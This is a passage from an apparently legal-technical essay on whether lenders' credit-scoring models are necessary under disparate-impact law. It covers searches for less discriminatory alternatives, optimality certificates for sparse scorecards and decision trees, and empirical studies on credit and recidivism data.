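### What the lender would give up

In the previous section's lending experiment, the formula underrated group B, so a better one could have cut both defaults and the disparity. Suppose now that the formula has no such flaw, and that a smaller disparity costs something:

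| | Current formula | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to group A | 4,200 (60%) | 3,990 (57%) |
| Loans to group B | 1,260 (42%) | 1,470 (49%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Defaults among 5,460 loans | 273 (5.00%) | 279 (5.11%) |

The alternative gives loans to 210 more people from group B but leads to six more defaults. Lenders often assume that three good loans make up for one default, a rule of thumb that appears in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024). On that basis, the current formula earns the profit of 4,368 good loans (5,187 repaid, minus three times 273) and the alternative earns that of 4,344, about half a percent less.

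Switching formulas also harms some applicants. Suppose both formulas approve the same 5,250 borrowers, but the alternative replaces 210 people from group A, 19 of whom would default, with 210 from group B, 25 of whom would default. Then 191 reliable people in group A lose a loan, 185 reliable people in group B gain one, and 25 people in group B get a loan they can't repay. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, warn that equalising outcomes can leave lenders making noisy, inaccurate decisions about the most vulnerable borrowers. They propose that regulators consider accuracy within each group as well as the gap in outcomes.

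The six extra defaults might also be due to chance. If the true default rate is 5%, the rate among 5,460 loans will typically differ from it by about 0.29 percentage points, or 16 defaults. The alternative's rate is only 0.11 points higher, so the lender could not use the two overall rates to show that the alternative is worse.

That comparison, however, ignores the fact that both formulas approve the same 5,250 borrowers. Their outcomes are identical under both formulas, so any luck in their repayments cancels out. A paired comparison uses only the 420 people on whom the formulas disagree, 210 approved by each. Chance typically shifts the difference in defaults between these two groups by about six, compared with about 23 if the formulas had lent to two unrelated sets of people. Six extra defaults could still be luck. But with ten times as many applicants and the same proportions, the 60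 extra defaults would be about three times the typical chance difference, and the lender could prove that the alternative was slightly less accurate, which the overall rates would still not show clearly.

### How developers search

The simplest search is to train the model repeatedly with small random changes, such as a different sample of past borrowers, and keep the version with the smallest disparity among those that are accurate enough. Reweighting makes some past cases count for more in training. If the data contains few borrowers from group B, the developer might count each of them three times so that their repayment records have more effect on the model.

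In penalised training, the program minimises prediction error plus a penalty for disparity between groups. A larger penalty narrows the gap but usually causes more errors, so the developer tries several values. *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, by the online lender Upstart, describes a version in which a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and the training penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate.

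Developers can also change the features. In an example that Gillis and colleagues cite from a 1994 policy statement by federal agencies, lenders that use gross income underrate many elderly people, whose income is more often untaxed. A lender could count untaxed income at a higher value. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) suggests adding the protected trait to the model as a diagnostic to find suspect features. In its hypothetical example, changes of surname and joint bank accounts predict default only because they reveal divorce, so they lose all their predictive power once marital status is in the model. Developers should drop such a feature if another can replace it without loss of accuracy.

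Most searches for a less discriminatory algorithm stay within one kind of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this a vertical search and proposes a horizontal search across different kinds of model, with mortgage lending as its case study.

None of these methods can show that no better model exists. Gillis and colleagues use integer programming, which can show this for formulas that add up weighted features. Their program looks for the weights that minimise the gap between groups without rejecting a larger share of people who would repay, or accepting a larger share of people who would default, than the current formula does. Each past borrower gets a variable that equals 1 if the formula is wrong about that person and 0 otherwise, so the program counts actual mistakes, whereas ordinary training uses a smooth approximation.

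The software divides the possible formulas into batches and discards a batch once it can prove that nothing in it beats the best formula found so far. During the search, it can report the smallest gap found and a lower limit on the possible gap. When the two are equal, the developer has an optimality certificate, a computed proof that no formula of this kind has a smaller gap on this data.

### What the searches found

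Gillis and colleagues tested their method on public datasets of home-equity credit lines, German credit records and Adult. They trained an ordinary model on 60% of each dataset, searched for an alternative on another 20% and checked the result on the rest. They ran 18 searches, covering two kinds of model and three market conditions for each dataset. Every search found a less discriminatory model, and 14 certified it as the best possible, often within minutes. They measured the gap between groups in how often the model wrongly rejected good borrowers, whereas courts usually look at the gap in selection rates.

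On the remaining 20%, the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18 cases. The accuracy limits held up much less well. In one search on the home-equity data, the groups were people with short and long credit records, which the researchers used as a stand-in for a protected trait:

| | Gap in wrongful rejections | Good borrowers rejected | Defaulters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used in the search, current model | 13.9% | 52.3% | 9.6% |
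| Data used in the search, alternative | 3.3% | 50.9% | 8.6% |
| New data, current model | 10.2% | 51.2% | 11.6% |
| New data, alternative | 2.3% | 52.1% | 12.6% |

The alternative was better in every respect on the data used to find it. On new data it still narrowed the gap, but it accepted more defaulters and rejected more good borrowers than the lender's own model. In all twelve searches on the home-equity and German data, the alternative accepted a larger share of defaulters than the current model on new data, sometimes about twice the share or more. A lender could fairly argue that these alternatives did not meet its business need. But in most of the twelve searches the alternative also rejected fewer good borrowers, so a stricter threshold might have solved part of the problem.

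*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test for this problem. An analyst splits the data in half at random, uses one half to find a candidate model, and checks on the other half whether the candidate is more accurate for both groups and has a smaller gap. Because an analyst could keep splitting the data until a lucky split gave the desired answer, the procedure is repeated several times. The median p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong) must then be below 0.025 for a test at the 5% significance level.

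A statistical test of whether an algorithm's disparity can be reduced without losing accuracy has been applied to the hospital software that predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness, using records of 48,784 patients. The alternative algorithms enrolled 3% of patients, as the software did, and accuracy was measured as the average number of chronic illnesses among those enrolled. In one of seven splits of the data, switching to an alternative raised that average from 6.33 to 7.44 for Black patients and from 5.14 to 7.35 for white patients, which narrowed the gap from 1.19 to 0.09. The median p-value across the splits was 0.0001. The data supported cutting the disparity by as much as 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group.

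With accuracy measured by the cost of the enrolled patients' care, the test no longer found a significant improvement, so the outcome again depends on which need the hospital claims. A test that finds no improvement is also weak evidence for a defendant, because a different search method might have found a better candidate.

### Gains that disappear, and limits on searching

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) warns mainly about claimants who search for an alternative model with hindsight. For example, a rule could accept only the people in the old data who repaid, plus everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity among the new applicants, but it would be useless because it has only memorised who repaid. Complicated models can do this less obviously. A claimant with access to past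 records can therefore almost always produce a model that looks better than the defendant's.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court should ask whether one can reasonably expect the alternative model to be as accurate, and significantly less discriminatory, on people whose data were not used to build it. This is easiest to judge if both models are of the same kind. If a lender used a simple formula because it had little data, a court should be suspicious of a large neural network that outperforms the formula on that data.

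The answer can also depend on which data should count. Suppose a lender picked one of two models that looked equally good in testing, and data from later applicants showed that the other had a smaller gap between groups. The later data is a good reason to switch, but it doesn't show that the lender did anything wrong when it chose. A court could therefore reasonably use only the data the lender had at the time when deciding on damages for past applicants, and use all of it when ordering changes for the future.

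They tried a simple search, training up to 100 models on resampled data and keeping the one with the smallest gap. On the Adult data, this cut the selection-rate gap on new people by 4.5 percentage points for one kind of model and by two points or less for others. Predictions improved for some kinds of model and worsened for others. On the German data, they found no significant reduction. The search often missed the model that later turned out to be the least discriminatory, and on the German data it picked that model less than 2% of the time. A claimant who finds a rejected, fairer model in the defendant's files therefore needs to show that it looked fairer at the time.

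Defendants might argue that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict mathematically, and Laufer and colleagues work out when they do. Suppose 90% of the lender's group A applicants and 80% of its group B applicants would repay, which makes 8,700 good borrowers and 1,300 defaulters. A perfect forecaster would accept exactly the good borrowers. To equalise the selection rates, it would have to reject 700 of them from group A, or 8% of all good borrowers. If a model's rating is the share of good borrowers it accepts minus the share of defaulters it accepts, the perfect forecaster gets 1 and the equalised version 0.92. Any model rated 0.92 or less has, in theory, an equally good alternative with no disparity. The lender's formula is rated only 0.39, because it accepts 60% of good borrowers and 21% of defaulters.

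The conflict is therefore too distant to help most defendants. But the proof assumes that someone knows who will repay, and it doesn't show that a real formula could produce the less harmful score.

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a manageable time. They also prove that a developer with full information can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes. If a claimant has to show that a meaningful improvement was possible, a lender can defend itself by using a model so close to the best that no such improvement remains.

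### Who should have to search

Black and colleagues argue that a company should have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before it deploys a scoring model. Developers already try many versions to find the most accurate one, so comparing their disparities adds little work. A rejected applicant has neither the data nor the code to do this. Black and colleagues also argue that a disparity is not necessary if reasonable effort would have avoided it, which would mean that alternatives already matter at the second step, where the defendant bears the burden of proof.

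The argument that firms should have to look for less discriminatory alternatives has some precedent. Soon after Griggs, the Fourth Circuit held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer proving business necessity must show that no acceptable alternative would do as well with less racial impact. The Uniform Guidelines likewise directed employers to look for alternatives as part of a validity study. But under Title VII the complaining party must now demonstrate the alternative, which makes the argument hard to win in employment cases. It is stronger as a proposal for legislators and regulators, and the CFPB had moved towards it in 2023, before abandoning disparate impact altogether.

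Fagan thinks claimants should remain responsible for finding an equally accurate but less harmful score, provided they can get the data. He doubts that anyone could trust a defendant to carry out a costly search for evidence against itself. His worry is fair, but a claimant usually gets the data only after surviving a motion to dismiss, and many applicants never learn that a score led to their rejection. It would be sensible for the company to search and keep records, and for the claimant to test those records in court.

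*The Fair Lending Model*, published in June 2026 by the technology-policy nonprofit Upturn, draws on 35 interviews with people who work in and around fair lending. It found that financial firms have basic practices for preventing discrimination that are largely absent outside finance, but that they vary widely in how they search for less discriminatory models.

Companies object that a search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule for random retraining. The developer first decides how much reduction in the gap would justify the cost of training one more model. After each model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will improve on the best so far, and multiplies it by the largest possible improvement. The result is an upper limit on the expected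 gain from training another model, and the developer stops when it falls below the chosen amount.

Suppose the lender has trained 100 models and the best has a gap of eight percentage points. With 95% confidence, the chance that the next model has a smaller gap is at most 7.4%. The gap can't shrink by more than eight points, so the expected reduction is at most 0.6 points. After 1,000 models it is at most 0.08 points. In tests on public data about income, employment and mortgages, the actual reduction from each further model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. Hays and colleagues trained about four million models for roughly $165 of computing.

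Lenders' own models use far more data and cost more to train, and they may vary less between training runs. The certificate also covers only the procedure that the developer repeated, so a lender that retrains one model 1,000 times with a bad set of features has not tested better features.

### How much accuracy "equally effective" allows

Few alternatives will match the current model exactly, so a lot depends on how much loss the law tolerates. Hays and colleagues point out that HUD's 2020 rule excluded materially costlier alternatives, but that in 2023 HUD said some added cost would not by itself disqualify an alternative. Black and colleagues read the older case law as allowing some extra cost.

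In the best-known practical dispute, an advocacy group reported in 2020 that Upstart's use of education data could make loans more expensive for graduates of a historically Black university. Upstart, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often, and it identified alternatives with smaller gaps and comparable performance. Black and colleagues stress that the monitor's search was fairly limited and did not cover every stage of development.

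Upstart and the monitor could not agree on what counted as comparable performance, and the final report in March 2024 recorded their disagreement. The monitor wanted to accept an alternative model if its performance fell within the range of statistical uncertainty around the current model's. Upstart objected that a model within that range could still be less accurate.

The invented lender's example partly supports both the monitor and Upstart. Its alternative falls well inside the uncertainty around a 5% default rate, so it would probably pass the monitor's test. A paired comparison on enough loans would prove that the alternative causes slightly more defaults, as Upstart feared. But the amount of data should not settle the legal question. The monitor's approach would make a small lender accept larger losses than a big one, because its measurements are noisier, while a rule that any provable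 loss defeats the alternative would let a big lender reject almost anything.

It is more sensible to ask whether the loss matters to the business. For the invented lender, the question is whether about half a percent of profit justifies rejecting 210 more people from group B. Under HUD's 2013 rule, a court could decide that it does not, because the rule doesn't require the alternative to be equally effective. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, a comparable loss in hiring would probably defeat the claim, because the alternative's effectiveness would be reasonably debatable.

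Dai and colleagues warn that when the allowed loss is fixed and the dataset is large, the average near-best model loses almost as much as allowed. A company that allows a two-point loss and picks one of these models at random should therefore expect to lose about two points.

### Using race in the search

Comparing selection rates by race requires knowing or estimating people's race. The 191 reliable people from group A who lose their loans under the alternative could therefore argue that the lender chose the formula because of race, which would be disparate treatment.

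The strength of this objection depends on how the search uses race. A formula that adds points for membership of group B is plainly disparate treatment. In penalised training, race influences the weights, but the finished formula does not use an applicant's race and gives two people with identical features the same score. In the mildest version, the developer trains every model without race and uses race only to compare the results.

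Legal scholars disagree about the cases in between. Fagan cites Pauline Kim, who argues that some ways of removing bias do not discriminate and need no special justification, and Jason Bent, who thinks race-aware methods need the same justification as affirmative action. Kim's position seems stronger where the lender only compares finished models. The third step involves finding an alternative with a smaller disparity, so the law can hardly forbid measuring disparities. Group A's applicants also have no obvious right to the more discriminatory of two equally accurate formulas. The argument weakens if the alternative is less accurate, because the lender then has no reason except race to prefer it. In employment, Ricci at least leaves employers room to consider fairness while designing a test.

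Lenders now face a more specific risk, because the proxy ban in the amended Regulation B also covers attempts to favour a protected group. A lender can fairly safely drop a feature because it adds nothing to accuracy, but adding a feature mainly because people in that group tend to have it is much riskier, even if the feature also predicts repayment.

If courts allowed only the mildest method, lenders would probably find smaller improvements. On the German data, Dai and colleagues estimate that picking the fairest of 40 random models within two points of the best would cut the gap in selection rates by 46%, whereas direct optimisation removed the whole gap with a margin of less than half a point. On the health records, random sampling across all possible models achieved little, but sampling only simple formulas worked better.

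## Whether a simpler score would do

A claimant can propose a smaller model than the defendant's. Defendants who use hundreds of features usually say that they need them all for accuracy, and some of those features may stand in for race or sex. If ten features predict default as well as 300 do, the lender did not need the other 290. For some kinds of sparse model (one that uses few features or rules), a computer can now put firm limits on the accuracy lost by simplifying.

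### Why dropping features one at a time misleads

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), which predates the agency's retreat from disparate impact, describes examinations of car lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand features. The lenders kept any feature that appeared to improve accuracy and did not have to measure by how much. They had identified the features that best predicted protected traits but had no evidence of a clear business reason for using them. With so many features, they also had trouble checking whether some combination acted as a proxy for a protected trait.

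The obvious test is to remove a feature, retrain the model and see whether the model gets worse. Suppose a lender's model includes the age of the oldest account, the average age of all accounts and the number of years since the first loan. Removing any one of them barely worsens the model, because the other two carry nearly the same information. An analyst might conclude that the lender needs none of them, but that would be wrong if removing all three led to 40 more defaults. If the analyst removes a feature without retraining, it looks more important than it is, because training set the remaining weights to work alongside it.

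A better question is how well any score using at most ten features could do. There are about 1.4 billion billion ways to pick ten features from 300, too many to try, so the answer depends on how well a program searches them.

### Scorecards and short trees

The most familiar sparse model is the scorecard, which adds up small whole numbers of points. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give an example that estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant:

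| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Well-defined edge | −5 |
| Spiky edge | 2 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 |

A 65-year-old with an oval, well-defined lesion gets −4 points, which a second table converts into a risk of 13.8%. This scorecard had an AUC of 0.853 on patients whose data the program had not used to build it.

People have often made scorecards by fitting a formula with ordinary weights and rounding them to whole numbers, which can badly distort the score. Weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so three features vanish and the most important one counts no more than either of the next two. Doubling the weights before rounding gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which is much closer to the original proportions. FasterRisk first picks features by adding one at a time and keeping the ten best partial scores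 at each stage. It then looks for other sets of features that fit almost as well, and tries many multipliers before rounding the weights. This takes minutes on a laptop and produces a collection of good scorecards. There is a proven limit on how much the rounding can hurt, but no proof that FasterRisk finds the best set of features.

A decision tree is the other common sparse model. It asks a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment in the last two years, and each path ends in a leaf that contains the decision. Most programs grow trees greedily, choosing whichever question looks best at each point and never revisiting the choice. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which greedy trees were one to two percentage points less accurate on average than the best possible trees, and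 ten points less accurate on some datasets. Greedy trees can also be needlessly large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows one with 16 leaves next to an optimal tree with nine for the same standard test problem. An ordinary tree's inaccuracy is therefore weak evidence that a lender needs 300 features.

### How a program proves that it has found the best

GOSDT, a program for finding optimal trees that Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, minimises a total of error and size:

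*R* = share of wrong decisions + *λ* × number of leaves

The user picks *λ*, the penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than 1% of decisions. A tree with five leaves that misjudges 20% of applicants has a total of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

GOSDT finds the tree with the lowest total by discarding whole families of trees at once, as Gillis and colleagues' software did with formulas. This method is called branch and bound. Suppose the best tree so far has a total of 0.25, and the program reaches an unfinished tree with three leaves. It will not divide two of those leaves any further, and those two already misjudge 23% of all applicants. Even if the rest of the tree were perfect, its total would be at least 0.23 + 0.03 = 0.26, so the program drops every tree that could grow out of it. The program also saves time by solving the problem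 for each group of applicants only once, however many sequences of questions lead to that group.

If three applicants have identical features and only two of them repaid, every tree must misjudge at least one of them. Counting these unavoidable mistakes gives another lower bound on any tree's total.

The program has its optimality certificate when the lower bound equals the best total found so far. If the user stops it early, the difference between the two, called the optimality gap, is the most that further searching could improve the total. *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) notes that STreeD, another tree solver, reports no lower bound if it runs out of time. The paper had to substitute a weak bound of its own, which made the gaps look large. An expert's testimony that a program ran all night and found nothing better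 therefore doesn't necessarily prove that nothing better exists.

Similar methods work for scores that add up weighted features. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, certify the best score that uses at most a chosen number of features. For each family of scores, their program loosens the limit on features, which makes the problem easy but the answer too optimistic, and uses that answer as the family's lower bound. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) presents a faster version. In tests that included artificial data with a limit of ten features, it consistently closed the gap on larger problems where two leading commercial solvers struggled to do so in the time allowed.

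Finding the best possible decision tree is harder. In 2021, the best programs needed up to about ten minutes for thousands of records and a few dozen yes-or-no features. Babbar and colleagues' SPLIT method is over a hundred times faster than earlier optimal methods because it searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves. This shortcut loses very little accuracy, but SPLIT does not guarantee that its tree is the best possible.

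### The lender's ten-feature score

Suppose the lender's full model uses 300 features. It makes 5,460 loans, of which 273 default. An analyst asks a solver for the score with at most ten features that would have made the same number of loans with the fewest defaults. The best one it finds has 285. By the time the analyst stops it, the solver has divided the possible scores like this:

| Family of ten-feature scores | Fewest defaults possible | Result |
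|---|---|---|
| Without length of credit history | 301 | Discarded |
| With length of credit history, without income | 290 | Discarded |
| With both | 281 | Still open |

The 285-default score uses both features. The solver discarded the other two families because no score in them could match it. The best score in the remaining family has between 281 and 285 defaults, so the optimality gap is four. The extra 290 features therefore reduce defaults by 8 to 12 on these data.

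The lower bound matters to the lender because, without it, a claimant could argue that a longer search would have found a ten-feature score as good as the full model. If the solver had stopped with a bound of 270, the claimant could still argue this, since the best ten-feature score might beat the full model.

The certificate helps the defence only if 8 defaults matter to the business. By the rule of thumb that three good loans make up for one default, the full model earns as much profit as 4,368 good loans, and the best ten-feature score earns as much as 4,320 to 4,336, which is 0.7% to 1.1% less. The default rate is 5.0% with the full model and about 5.2% with the ten-feature score. A lender that treats those two rates as the same in its own forecasts would have trouble arguing that the difference makes the full model necessary.

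According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), courts and regulators have been vague about how much loss of accuracy is acceptable, and lenders have developed rules of thumb. Some accept an alternative that is within one or two percentage points of the current model, or within its margin of statistical uncertainty. Others accept a less accurate one if it still outperforms an earlier version of their own system. The ten-feature score misjudges 16 to 24 more people out of 10,000, about 0.2 percentage points, so it is easily within the one-or-two-point limit. The comparison with an earlier version seems especially awkward for a defendant, because it is hard to argue that the business cannot manage with the ten-feature score if that score outperforms the model the lender was using profitably three years ago.

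When removing a proxy reduces accuracy somewhat, Fagan suggests legal caps on how strongly a feature can act as a proxy. These caps would leave some room to drop such features if the loss of accuracy appears small.

A smaller model also makes rejections easier to explain, a benefit that a count of defaults leaves out. Lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, and anyone can read those reasons off a ten-line scorecard. CFPB examiners found that car lenders with very large models had not checked whether the reasons they gave were accurate.

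### When ten features are enough

Suppose instead that the search finds a ten-feature score with 273 defaults, the same as the full model. The claimant then needs no lower bound or certificate, because the score itself shows that a good simple score exists, and the lender can check it by running it on the same data. Claimants can therefore use a fast program like FasterRisk, which offers no guarantee. A defendant who claims that no simple score is good enough needs a program that can prove it.

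The match would show that the lender did not need the other 290 features to reach this default rate. It would not show that dropping them helps group B. Here are two ten-feature scores that both match the full model:

| | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | Impact ratio | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4,200 (60%) | 1,260 (42%) | 0.70 | 273 |
| Ten-feature score X | 4,130 (59%) | 1,330 (44%) | 0.75 | 273 |
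| Ten-feature score Y | 4,270 (61%) | 1,190 (40%) | 0.65 | 273 |

Score X is a less discriminatory alternative. Score Y would widen the disparity, so a claimant who had found only Y could not win at the third step. She might still argue at the second step that the extra features were unnecessary, but if the court agreed, it would push the lender towards a score that rejects more people from her own group. Both sides should therefore compare the disparities of several good scorecards, which is easy because programs like FasterRisk produce a collection of them.

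### Experiments on credit and reoffending

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tested how many features a lender needs, using records from Lending Club, an online platform. They trained models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. About a fifth of the borrowers defaulted. The researchers ranked the 87 features by importance and rebuilt some of the models with only the top of the list. The table gives the AUC of each model on the later loans:

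| Model | All 87 features | Top 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, the standard weighted formula | 0.665 | not reported |
| XGBoost, which adds up many small trees | 0.669 | 0.664 |
| Explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per feature | 0.674 | 0.672 |

The more readable of the two newer models was also the most accurate, and it lost almost no accuracy when cut from 87 features to 20. Schwartz and colleagues saw no substantial improvement beyond ten features. Letting pairs of features interact raised one measure of accuracy by at most 0.4%.

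That result seems to weaken a lender's defence of using hundreds of features, but the experiment has limits. The researchers did not tune the models extensively, so XGBoost might have done better with more tuning. All the records concern loans that the platform actually made, so some features may look weaker than they are, as the call centre's score did among the people it hired. Most importantly, one of the ten features is the borrower's FICO credit score, which comes from another company's model. A scorecard that uses it is therefore less simple than it looks, and it carries over any disparity that model produces.

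*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) compared methods for predicting whether released prisoners would offend again. On many of the problems, scorecards with optimised whole-number points were as accurate as the most powerful complex models. Two standard greedy decision-tree programs did not produce models that were both accurate and readable, so the result depended on optimising the simple model properly.

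In 2018, Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS, the commercial score that courts in Broward County used, with a formula based only on age and the number of previous convictions. The formula correctly predicted whether someone would reoffend about 67% of the time, and COMPAS about 65%. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) reviews this and similar studies and finds no clear benefit from complex models in predicting reoffending. If somebody challenged a score like COMPAS for its racial disparity, the defendant could hardly argue that the score had to be complex to be accurate.

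Recent work suggests that the choice of simple model matters. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) tested a new way of building scorecards on twelve datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, its scorecards needed on average 60% fewer rules than those from AutoScore, an existing program, with competitive accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of readable model, including optimal trees, on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. No kind was consistently best, and a dataset's properties were little help in predicting which would do best. A defendant who tried only one kind of simple model before giving up should expect the claimant's expert to try the others.

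### Where complex models win

Complex models do better on some lending data. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a 2015 benchmark in which Lessmann and colleagues ran 41 methods on several credit datasets. Methods that combine many models had AUCs three to five points (0.03 to 0.05) higher, whereas the whole spread in the Lending Club experiment was under one point. A four-point gain could be worth a lot of money to a large lender, and a court that takes business necessity seriously should consider it.

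Complexity seems to help most when a lender has many raw features and many borrowers. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) built a credit score from more than 500 features in US credit records and trained it on over 200,000 borrowers. A linear formula using a few key features predicted default considerably worse.

The same study found that the gap between the approval rates of minority and non-minority applicants was 4.5 percentage points with the unrestricted complex model. The simple formula reduced it by only 1.0 point. Blattner and colleagues then kept the complex model but had a hypothetical regulator restrict it. Because the regulator cannot read the whole model, it summarises the score using a few features and limits that summary. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the summary used the features that best described the score overall. It fell to nearly zero when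 the summary used the features that best revealed an applicant's group, and the score still predicted default well.

This evidence supports a lender that says it needs a complex model, but undermines one that says it needs its own complex model with a gap of 4.5 points. It is weaker evidence about the best that simple models could achieve, because Blattner and colleagues compared the complex model with an ordinary regression and did not search for the best possible scorecard. Nobody computed a lower bound, and an optimised scorecard might have lost less accuracy.

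### What a certificate does not prove

A certificate covers only the features that the analyst gave the solver. If the lender never collected rent payments, the solver could not consider them, even though they might have replaced fifty other features. Solvers for trees also usually need yes-or-no features, so someone has to turn income into questions such as whether it exceeds $40,000. Lin and colleagues constructed a small dataset where a common shortcut for choosing these cut-offs lowered the accuracy of the best possible tree from 93.5% to 92.2%. The solver correctly certified the worse tree as optimal for those cut-offs. A defendant who wanted simple models to look bad could therefore prepare the features badly and still obtain a valid certificate. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up the search with guesses taken from a complex model, in tests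 that included COMPAS and FICO data, and the guarantee then depends partly on that model.

The proof also applies to only one kind of model and one objective. The lender's solver showed that no weighted formula with ten features gives fewer than 281 defaults, but a short tree or a set of curves might give 274. Many programs minimise a smooth measure of error over everyone's predicted risk, while the lender cares about who falls above the threshold. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) optimises scorecards directly for the benefit of the resulting decisions, which is closer to what a business necessity defence is about.

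The lender's most serious problem is that the full model's advantage may not hold for future applicants. A model with 300 features can fit chance patterns in past data far more easily than one with ten, so it may avoid some defaults only in that data. On the next 10,000 applicants, the full model might have 290 defaults and the ten-feature score 291. The lender should therefore cross-validate both scores, but even a difference that holds up on new data could be luck. Suppose the counts there are again 273 and 285. The two scores accept the same 5,000 borrowers and each accepts 460 others, of whom 68 default under the full model and 80 under the simple one. Chance typically shifts a difference like that by about 11 defaults, so a difference of 12 could easily be luck.

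An ordinary certificate also contains no information about disparity, because the solver was minimising defaults. An analyst can add a limit on disparity, or minimise disparity subject to a limit on defaults, as in the integer programs that Gillis and colleagues used on weighted formulas. A certificate from that search would show the court whether any ten-feature score could match the lender's results with less disparity.

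### Kleinberg and Mullainathan's objection to simplicity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain conditions, any simple rule can be made more accurate and fairer at once.

They imagine an employer, college or lender that ranks applicants and accepts the top share. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group and has a true value to the business. A rule's efficiency is the average value of the people it accepts, and its equity is the share of them from the disadvantaged group. A simple rule, such as a short decision tree or a ten-feature score, treats some applicants with different features as the same and scores them all at their average value.

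The theorem holds under four conditions. Two people with identical features must have the same true value, whichever group they belong to. If one combination of features is more valuable than another, it must have a higher ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people. Every combination must occur in both groups, and no averages may be equal by coincidence. Then for every simple rule there is another rule that is at least as good on efficiency and equity whatever share of applicants the business accepts, and strictly better on both for at least one share.

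In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, an employer has 650 jobs and 1,000 applicants from each group. Applicants with both experience and a certificate do the job well, and almost nobody else does.

| | Both | Experience only | Certificate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 600 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Disadvantaged group | 50 | 150 | 200 | 600 |

A simple rule looks only at experience. It has 1,000 experienced applicants for the 650 jobs and picks among them at random. Compare it with two other rules:

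| Rule | Hires who do the job well | Hires from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 423 (65%) | 130 (20%) |
| Experience and certificate | 650 (100%) | 50 (8%) |
| Experience only, but first hire everyone from the disadvantaged group who has both | 429 (66%) | 145 (22%) |

The last rule is more efficient than the simple one and hires more people from the disadvantaged group, as the theorem implies. But it uses group membership, which would be disparate treatment if the groups were racial. The full rule that ignores group membership is far more efficient than the simple one but hires fewer than half as many people from the disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that their improved rules may need to use group membership. They note that the groups need not be legally protected ones, since a college may openly consider where its applicants grew up.

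The theorem therefore helps a defendant much less than its title suggests. It guarantees that some better rule exists, but that rule may be unlawful, and it may not be the defendant's own complex model. The theorem also compares simple rules with the true value of every applicant, whereas a real model estimates that value from limited and sometimes biased data. If supervisors' ratings or teachers' letters understate one group's ability, the first condition fails. A general version of the theorem does cover group-blind scorecards, if each total score is valued at the true average value of the people who receive it.

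Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other result is more useful to a court. Among the experienced applicants in the example, 75% of the advantaged group would do the job well, compared with 25% of the disadvantaged group. An employer that sees only experience can hire better people by also considering group membership, which hurts the disadvantaged group. An employer that sees both features has no such reason to consider group membership. They prove that, under the same conditions, this happens with every group-blind rule that lumps together people of different value. They connect it to a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in employers' responses to applications grew after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records. A court that orders an employer to drop a feature should consider whether the employer's recruiters will start guessing at the missing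 information from an applicant's race.

### Whether courts would use this evidence

No court appears to have relied on an optimality certificate to decide whether a score was necessary. The European Banking Authority has, however, advised banks that use machine learning to calculate their capital needs to avoid using too many features or choosing complex models where simpler ones give similar results. The EBA (2023) repeated its recommendations after a consultation. The advice is about keeping risk models understandable and doesn't mention discrimination, but a claimant could cite it as evidence that unnecessary complexity is bad practice in lending.

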